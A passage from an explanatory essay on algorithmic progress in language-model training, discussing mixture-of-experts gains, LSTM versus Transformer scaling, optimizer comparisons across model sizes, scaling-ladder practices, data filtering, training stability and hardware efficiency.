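From these runs they predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower final loss and did slightly better on practical tests, with less than a seventh of the compute.

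This test is much closer to frontier scale than anything in Gundlach's study, but it confirms the size of the gain at only one scale and doesn't show whether the gain grows. Because both models were trained on the same data, neither had the best split of compute between model size and data for its design. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the dense model was too small for a trillion tokens, and a larger dense model trained on fewer tokens might have narrowed the gap.

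Other estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts vary widely. Forethought cites *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP and finds that the gain grows with compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7- to 11-fold and consider the 7 more reliable. The 11 comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also differ in many other ways.

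*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the gain always grows. It derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks when model size is measured by the parameters used per token. Adding experts would then mainly shift the scaling curve, so the gain would be closer to constant. The overhead of routing can also determine which design is better at a given size.

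Tian and colleagues' direct measurements deserve more weight than a constant factor of two, at least for recent designs. If the gain were sevenfold instead of twofold, Gundlach's total for 2023 would rise to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share would rise from 88% to about 97%. Progress measured against dense Transformers would also no longer be zero. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of adding experts may be scale-dependent, but these fall outside the period they study.

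### How far the lines can be trusted

In Epoch AI's assessment of the study, Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the argument about scale plausible but objects to how far it extrapolates. The extrapolation from the experiments to 10^23 FLOP spans about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's line has to stay straight for more than eight, because the largest LSTM in the study trained on roughly 10^17 FLOP, while one that matched a 2023 model would need 3,360 times 10^22, or over 3 × 10^25.

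Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more informative because the second test also changed losses that the experiments had already measured. In every case, the two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the progress. Changing the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect.

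The exponents have a statistical error of at most 0.001, much smaller than the 0.0065 that corresponds to a 25% change. But that error only describes how well a straight line fits these runs, and a better-trained LSTM could have a different slope.

The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They used a recipe from before the Transformer, with one layer at every size. Following that recipe, they adjusted the LSTM's weights on stretches of 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from connections across 128 tokens. This may have hurt the larger LSTMs more than the smaller ones, since a network usually learns the simplest short-range patterns first.

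In the researchers' checks, a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at all scales, and turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Their Transformer's exponent also agrees with other work on similar data, but they had no comparable result for the LSTM. Their tests of gradient descent also give reason for caution, because it performed very badly with large batches of text but came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW with a small batch and the right settings.

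Earlier studies disagree on whether designs differ in slope. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformer speech models had a steeper curve than LSTM speech models, which supports Gundlach's result. Bansal and colleagues compared several designs in 2022, including a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer, and found little difference in how fast loss fell with more data.

The xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, complicates the comparison further. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 dense Transformers and xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Like LSTMs, xLSTMs carry a memory forward, but they can process many tokens in parallel during training. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every amount of compute tested. Its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute for a Transformer's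 attention grows with the square of the length. Because the models trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute could have more parameters than the best Transformer.

Beck and colleagues show that the xLSTM, a network without attention, can keep up with a dense Transformer across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, up to the level at which Gundlach's lines put the plain LSTM hundreds of times behind. The xLSTM benefits from years of later research, so this doesn't show that a 2012 LSTM would have scaled well. The large gain therefore depends on the comparison with one particular old design, and most of it might disappear if the reference were a better-developed recurrent network.

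The study also omits many innovations. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists more than a dozen from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with a twofold gain. A co-author of the study replied that it was meant to explain an estimate for 2012 to 2023, so later innovations are outside its scope. Training data also improved during those years, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effect. They cite a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the best one. They also note that better data might change the exponents, so their experiments can't show how much of the remaining gap it explains or whether its contribution grows with scale.

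## Why do improvements found in small experiments fade in large ones?

Laboratories test most new ideas on small models because large runs cost too much to repeat. When a developer increases model size and training data in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one run with a billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Even so, they note, experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

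A laboratory that relies on small tests can adopt an idea that helps only small models, and its large run then gains nothing or does worse. It can also discard an idea that would have helped only large models. The second mistake is harder to notice, because nobody does the large run that would reveal it. In the worked cases, a laboratory testing at low compute would choose the shallower curve over the steeper one, although only the steeper one raises the frontier.

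### Optimizers at different model sizes

The most detailed evidence concerns optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and use its structure. Muon, for example, rescales each adjustment so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh the rest. Researchers who introduced new optimizers often claimed that their optimizers reached the same loss with half the training.

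In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternative optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, mostly on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They searched separately for each optimizer's best settings at the three smaller sizes, then fitted curves to those settings to choose the ones for the largest model. They measured the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to match the alternative's final loss, divided by the amount the alternative had used.

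The highest speed-up over AdamW was 1.4, for the smallest model. The matrix-based optimizers gave a speed-up of about 1.3 at the middle sizes, but Muon and SOAP gave only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks (66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But when Wen and colleagues kept the model the same size and trained it on more text, the speed-up from the matrix-based optimizers grew.

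*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline in models of almost the same sizes. The researchers tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they used formulas to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, then kept a speed-up of around 1.4 times in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged, the speed-up quickly disappeared as the models grew.

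*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that better or worse tuning of AdamW can shift a measured speed-up by 0.2 to 0.3, which would account for most of the gap between 1.1 and 1.4. Qiu and colleagues checked their tuning more thoroughly. They doubled and halved the settings of all four optimizers on larger models and found no improvement. Wen and colleagues ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so their settings for Muon may have been further from the best. However, they trained on much more text per parameter, which is closer to current practice.

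*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) attributes part of the decline to weight decay. Its method instead holds constant the overall size of each weight matrix and of each adjustment to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's speed-up from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and the gain grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

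Other recent tests gave mixed results. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Muon's advantage shrank as the models grew, while the gain from their own optimizer, ADANA, which was as high as 40%, held steady or grew. ADANA's memory of past adjustments gets longer as training goes on. However, these runs used small batches of text, and Muon tends to do better with large ones.

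In the largest of these comparisons, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. With batches twice as large as AdamW's, Muon reached a lower loss and a higher average score in coding (63.5 against 59.0), but a lower one in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Khona and colleagues didn't estimate how much compute Muon saved, so their result doesn't show whether the saving had shrunk at this scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 also trained with Muon or a variant of it. This suggests that Muon remains useful in very large runs, but doesn't show how much compute it saves in them.

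A method that learns from less text can still take longer to train. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won every comparison between small language models trained on equal data, but AdamW led when training time was counted, because the standard Muon code took up over half of that time. Better code can reduce this overhead to under 10%, according to Wen and colleagues. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar conflict in diffusion models, where Muon's lower loss persisted from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner.

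Muon's advantage over AdamW may also fade after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW does better than Muon after fine-tuning on specific tasks if pretraining used enough text. Larger models reached this reversal with fewer tokens per parameter.

### Changes to the network

Proposed improvements to network designs have a longer record of failing to hold up. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in the same code, with models of about 220 million parameters, and found that most brought no improvement. These models were not large, so scale can't be the main explanation. Many of the gains apparently depended on the code or the tasks in the original experiments.

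*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten model designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design could change with size.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 experiment with 19 newer changes and larger models. They trained the unmodified design three times with different random starts to see how much its average on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes raised the average by clearly more than chance, one by 0.9 percentage points and the other by 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of these two, HybridNorm, broke down in all three attempts.

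Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, so they may have rejected some designs that needed different settings. One possible example is scalable softmax, which adjusts how sharply attention focuses on a few tokens. Their version lowered the average by 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. But according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection uses a gentler version in Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, to help it handle long texts. Zhao and colleagues had trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, which gave such a change little chance to help.

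### Where the gains go

Some gains measured in small experiments weren't real, because researchers had tuned the old method less carefully than the new one. Several papers on new optimizers copied their settings for AdamW, the older method, from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues nearly doubled AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate, and that speedup is as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers. Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the best settings can differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

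Good settings are harder to find for small models, so a poorly tuned baseline is likely to look worst at the smallest sizes, and the new method's apparent gain will shrink as models grow. Lourie and colleagues trained models with random settings and found that the share that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the results were too noisy to show any scaling law. They needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

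A real gain can also disappear because the best settings change with size. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in the settings can cancel a large saving. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. The effect can grow with scale. Suppose a new method has a true gain of 1.4 at every scale over the old method from the worked cases, but poor settings add 0.01 to its loss. Its measured gain would be 1.26 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.94 at 10^26, so at the frontier it would appear to need more compute than the old method. If large models are less sensitive to their settings, as Lourie and colleagues found, the added loss would shrink with scale and the measured gain would fade more slowly.

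Automated researchers can also make the mistake of reusing settings from small experiments without rechecking them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters and then with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase but raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent rechecked its old settings only after a person prompted it. The second phase also had ten times as many image categories, so model size may not have caused the reversal.

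Other gains appear only early in training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and as they do, the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times. Wen and colleagues found that changing a single setting, such as weight decay, could make loss fall faster at first and then level off too soon. They report that *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested supposedly efficient training methods on two older types of language model, also found that rankings could flip as the learning rate fell and that a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive. Stopping early can also hide good ideas. The fixed-size version of Muon, for example, starts slightly behind the ordinary one and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls.

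Instability can wipe out an improvement more abruptly. The optimizer SOAP keeps statistics on how the adjustments to different parameters are related, and its standard code refreshes them only about every ten steps to save time. Khona and colleagues found that with large batches these statistics went out of date early in training, and the optimizer overshot. A model with 621 million parameters recovered after some oscillation, so a laboratory that tested only at that size would have missed the fault. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged and the model ended up much worse than one trained with AdamW. Refreshing the statistics at every step, with the latest batch included, solved the problem, so a laboratory that had tested only the larger model might have rejected a good optimizer.

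### Climbing a ladder of runs

Laboratories test each change on a series of increasingly large models to catch fading gains before the final run. Reflection's test models for Beam used from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters per token, compared with 23.4 billion in the final model. Every model in a given test had the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same ratio of width to depth.

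Reflection first trains the current method at each size and fits a scaling law, L = a·C^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. It then trains a model with the proposed change at each size. If that model reaches loss L with compute C, its gain is

(1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

In the worked cases, the old method's excess loss at 10^22 FLOP is 0.631. A change that lowers it to 0.610 has a gain at fixed budget of 1.40. An error of 0.003 in the measured loss would make the gain wrong by about 0.07. Reflection ignores changes of less than 5% because random variation between runs can produce them.

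Reflection accepts a change if the gain is reliable across the sizes and the change doesn't harm stability or benchmark results. Occasionally it combines many proposals and uses them to train a model one step larger. If the result matches the projection, the combined method becomes the new baseline. These combined runs reveal changes that work separately but interfere with each other.

Whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale matters as much as how large it is. A change with gains of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 at successively larger sizes may be worthless in a run several steps larger, while one with gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is worth testing at a larger size. A rule that requires an improvement at every size would reject the more promising second change, because a gain of 1.0 is no improvement. Tests on very small models may not help much, since Reflection found little signal below 0.5 billion active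 parameters. Lourie and colleagues would probably attribute this to insufficient tuning, because they found regular scaling laws in models with only 4 million parameters.

Small runs must also reproduce the data shortage of the final run. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique, so much of its text was repeated. A small run would normally use each passage only once. Reflection therefore shrinks the pool of text in proportion to the length of the run, so that small runs repeat text as often as the final one will. Without this step, a strict filter could look good in small tests and then leave the final model with too little text.

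Beam's base model matched the loss that Reflection had predicted from its ladder. Training the model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 15 times as much as the 6-billion-parameter model would need with the same number of tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) reports that frontier laboratories also rely almost entirely on simple compute curves to project their largest runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites an accurate prediction for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but warns that only larger experiments can confirm such predictions. A successful prediction also doesn't show how the changes that the developers rejected at smaller scales would have performed at larger ones.

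Comparing two methods far beyond the tested range is harder than predicting one. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a Transformer's normalization layers before or after each layer's main calculation. Placing them before was better at every size where the loss curves were reliable. When the researchers let the two curves approach different irreducible losses, placing them after eventually became better, but it never did when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. The losses of small models are too far above that limit to show which assumption is right.

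*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes a similar weakness in curves fitted separately to each optimizer. It proposes giving all optimizers the same exponents and irreducible loss, which makes the fits much more stable. Sharing these values also makes the compute gain constant when developers split compute well between model size and data, so such a fit can't be used to test whether gains fade.

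The learning rate can affect how data mixtures rank in small experiments. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that mixtures ranked differently on small models trained at standard learning rates than on large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Training the small models at very low learning rates made the rankings much more reliable.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

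Testing hundreds of combinations of settings on a frontier model would cost too much, so developers need rules for adjusting the settings as models get larger. The best-known rule is maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

Each output of a neural network layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so doubling the network's width doubles the number of terms in each sum. Training tends to push these terms in the same direction, so if each weight changes by as much as before, the output changes by about twice as much. A learning rate that suited the narrow model may therefore make the wide one unstable. μP sets each layer's learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

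With AdamW, the learning rate for the network's inner layers should be inversely proportional to the network's width. With Muon, it should stay the same as width grows, because Muon limits the strength of each adjustment to a matrix. A developer who moves from a model of width 512 to one of width 4,096 should therefore divide AdamW's learning rate for these layers by eight and keep Muon's the same. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. They got the best results by combining μP with a weight decay inversely proportional to width.

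The mathematics behind μP is exact only for infinitely wide networks and a fixed number of training steps. The best learning rate still drifted with width for some optimizers, including SOAP, though splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size reduced the drift. Qiu and colleagues also advise testing more carefully when width changes by more than a factor of ten, because others found in larger experiments that μP can set the learning rate too high. Reflection took a more empirical approach for Beam, fitting a formula for the best learning rate and weight decay to the results of searches on its smaller models.

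### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

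This gain is the reduction in time needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it includes better use of the chips as well as better learning. Moving to a newly released software library for attention cut the time substantially in one record, and upgrading the general software that runs the training produced another. Such changes can help large runs too, but they don't reduce the number of operations a model needs in order to learn.

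Each run only has to reach the target loss, so the contest can't show how much lower the loss would go if contestants ran the new methods for the full 45 minutes. It also can't show which gains would survive at scale. The fastest run used less than about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. Contestants can choose every setting to suit this one model and target, and the list of records omits their failed attempts.

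Still, the third record introduced Muon, which developers have since used in models thousands of times larger. A related contest fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of minutes. According to Wen and colleagues, tuned Muon needed 3,325 steps in that contest and AdamW needed 5,625, a speed-up of 1.7. The more careful comparisons found speed-ups of only 1.1 to 1.4, and the AdamW figure comes from a single run. The fixed-size version of Muon also took 3,325 steps and reached almost the same loss, so a contestant would have had little reason to adopt it, although it at least doubled Muon's gain at 1.2 billion parameters.

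### How much compute past discoveries needed

Many useful ideas began in experiments that were small by current standards. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute for all its experiments. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, AdamW 1.8 × 10^19 and FlashAttention 6.2 × 10^20. Nine innovations needed almost no training compute, often because they reorganized a calculation without changing its result.

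Barnett concludes that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with eight H100 chips. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

These figures leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading laboratories and, often, the later runs that showed an idea still worked at scale. Those runs can use far more compute than the original discovery. NVIDIA's test of Muon on a 72-billion-parameter model used over a thousand times as much compute as all the experiments in the original Transformer paper. Restricting researchers to small experiments might therefore leave them with plenty of new ideas but little evidence about which ones would improve a frontier model.

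## Can an innovation raise the frontier without saving compute at lower levels?

An innovation can raise the frontier without reducing the compute needed for any earlier result if it lets developers use more compute than the old method could handle. In the worked cases, every method kept improving as compute grew. Suppose instead that the old method, with an excess loss of C^(−0.10), fails in runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 10^26 FLOP could get an excess loss no lower than 0.398 with the old method. A new method that follows the same curve but still works at 10^26 FLOP would reach 0.251. Its gain at fixed performance is 1 at every level the old method reached, so researchers who measured only compute savings would find no progress.

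### Model recipes and data from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (September 2026) tried to find out how much recent progress in pretraining came from better models and how much from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the network design, optimizer and training settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its developers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

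Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and collections on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best split between model size and data each time. Because the training text varied, comparing the models by their loss on one fixed text would have been unfair, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests.

At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain, and the change in model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. At about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and data once. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

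The compute gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Effects that add up in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute, because converting scores to compute depends on how scores rise with compute.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse on these tests of ordinary English than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The 3.7-fold gain also leaves out the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the largest gain in the component experiments, because the 2019 recipe already used a Transformer.

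Patel and Han argue that the main value of model research was to make more compute usable. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and much of the research removed these obstacles. This is a conjecture, since their largest budget was one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run. One would expect a small gain from model recipes at that scale if their explanation is right, but also if model research had achieved little. Evidence for their explanation has to come from much larger runs.

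### Better data for larger models

Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing much. They didn't test this either. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues partly support the idea, because unfiltered text overtook filtered text earlier in training when the model was larger. But with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through the text when the sample had 670 million tokens and about ten when it had 10 billion. So filtering probably still helps at today's frontier, though perhaps less than in Patel and Han's small models.

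Strict filtering becomes a disadvantage when a developer trains for a long time. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek-V4. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 60 trillion tokens, so a developer would have to repeat the filtered dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens about 16 times. Earlier work they cite found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data.

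A looser filter may stay useful for longer. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad text from a large collection rather than to select a tiny amount of the best text, which would lack diversity.

Data can also raise the frontier by teaching skills that ordinary web text hardly covers. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a model trained on ordinary web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns advanced mathematics. Much smaller models can learn the desired skills from text chosen to match them, so reproducing old results takes less compute. Very little text demonstrates skills such as proving new theorems, so developers generate examples artificially or pay experts to write them. Those examples would probably add little to a score on easy multiple-choice questions, so an experiment like Patel and Han's would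 miss most of their value.

When training text is limited, better training settings can make extra compute useful again. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that larger models and more passes through a fixed set of text eventually led to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't help with new text. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, loss kept falling as models grew.

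### Keeping large runs stable

Many failures in large runs come from signals that grow or shrink as they pass through the network. If each layer made a signal 10% stronger, the signal would less than double over six layers but become about 14,000 times as strong over 100. Developers therefore choose starting weights that keep signals at a steady strength. The sum of n independent terms is typically √n times as large as one term, so they divide the starting weights of a layer with n inputs by √n. They also use residual connections, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so that early signals can reach later layers directly.

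Attention has a similar problem. It scores each earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%. With scores of 20 and 10, the first gets 99.995%, and training can hardly correct the weights because small changes in the scores barely change them.

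Longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues therefore divided each score by the square root of the length in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer. They cite evidence that without this step, their type of attention matched an alternative when queries and keys were short but fell behind when they were long.

The scores became too large again in bigger models. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, found that training image models with around 8 billion parameters broke down after a few thousand steps. Normalizing the queries and keys before comparing them solved the problem. The researchers could then train a model with 22 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest earlier dense model of its kind. Accuracy on one difficult test of object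 recognition rose from 71.5% to 74.3%. This improvement came from the larger model, which required stable training.

*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) says that this normalization does little to reduce pretraining loss in small models. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that it improves image models' performance only modestly but makes their training much more stable. The paper also notes that the language models Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use the technique.

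Researchers can sometimes find such benefits in small experiments if they know what to measure. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the attention failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. Normalizing queries and keys prevented the failure there too. Without normalization, larger models failed at lower learning rates. The researchers used the growth of attention scores with model size to predict that a larger model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and a test run confirmed it. Testing a range of learning rates would have revealed the benefit of normalization, but a laboratory that compared only the lowest loss each small model reached could have missed it.

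This also suggests that the limit in the opening example is too sharp. A developer without the normalization might keep a large run stable by lowering the learning rate, though training would progress more slowly. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* describes most such obstacles as inefficiencies that start small and compound with scale. The normalization would then have a finite compute gain that grows with scale, as in the worked case with the steeper curve.

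Sometimes a promising design needs a second innovation before it works at scale. Hyper-connections replace the single running total with several parallel ones, and the network learns how to mix them. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered loss but made training unstable in a 27-billion-parameter model. The loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the combined mixing across layers amplified some signals by a factor of up to 3,000.

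Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek solved this by constraining the table of numbers that controls the mixing. No entry can be negative, and every row and column must add up to 1. Each new total is then a weighted average of the old ones, however many layers the signal passes through. Their method kept the benefit of hyper-connections and added 6.7% to training time with four parallel totals. *Motif 3* (2026) later adopted a modified version.

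### Getting more work from the chips

Some innovations make training faster while using more operations. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that saves time by reducing transfers to and from the chip's slower memory. The method splits attention's table of scores into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processors, and recalculates some values instead of storing them. For one GPT-2 model, it raised the number of operations in the attention calculation from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion but cut the time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 5.7 when measured by time, but fell to 0.89 of its previous level when measured in FLOP.

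The method also saves memory, which lets models work with longer texts. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that attention's memory use now grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on passages four times the usual length in 3.6 days, while an established program took 4.7 days at the usual length. The model trained on longer passages also had a lower perplexity, 17.5 instead of 18.2.

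Transformers with FlashAttention were also the first Transformers to do better than guessing on Path-X, a test of whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in an image. The model receives the image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens. Earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or scored around 50%, the level of guessing, while one with FlashAttention scored 61.4%. A compute saving can't be measured here because there is no earlier Transformer's success to compare it with.

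Parallel training made much larger models possible without reducing the operations they need. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 on a single V100 chip would take 288 years. The simplest way to spread the work across chips is data parallelism, in which each chip trains a copy of the model on different text. But *Megatron-LM* (2019) notes that the whole model must then fit on one chip, and GPT-3's parameters alone exceed the memory of any single chip available in 2021.

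Developers therefore split the model itself. They can divide the calculations within each layer among several chips, which worked well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight chips. Larger models have to span several servers, where communication between chips is slower. For these, Narayanan and colleagues also gave different layers to different servers and passed the text through them in pieces. In the basic version, chips with the last layers wait for the first piece to arrive, and chips with the first layers wait for the last piece to return. If the layers are divided into p stages and the text into m pieces, the waiting time is (p − 1)/m of the time spent computing. With eight stages, that is 88% for eight pieces but only 11% for 64.

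Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods to run a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of their theoretical peak speed. They estimated that training it would take about three months, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. Two years later, Djolonga and colleagues reached 54.9% of peak on different chips. At these rates, better use of each chip could at most roughly double the speed of a run. The larger benefit of parallel training was that it kept thousands of chips reasonably busy on a model too large for any one of them.

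The Transformer suits this kind of hardware because it processes a passage's tokens in parallel. Developers can keep chips busy with an LSTM by training on many passages at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many. The translation results showed that the Transformer also reduced the number of operations needed, which parallel training alone does not do.

### Reasoning models

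Reasoning models raised the frontier on many tasks with little extra training compute. Developers have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to write out many intermediate steps, which it can build on, check and abandon if they fail. Generating each token takes compute, so longer answers also give the model more computation per question.

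Reinforcement learning works poorly if the original model almost never succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so it usually gets no reward to learn from. With a success rate of 5%, the chance is 96%. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* suggests that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. The same technique might therefore have done little to improve the weaker models of a few years earlier.

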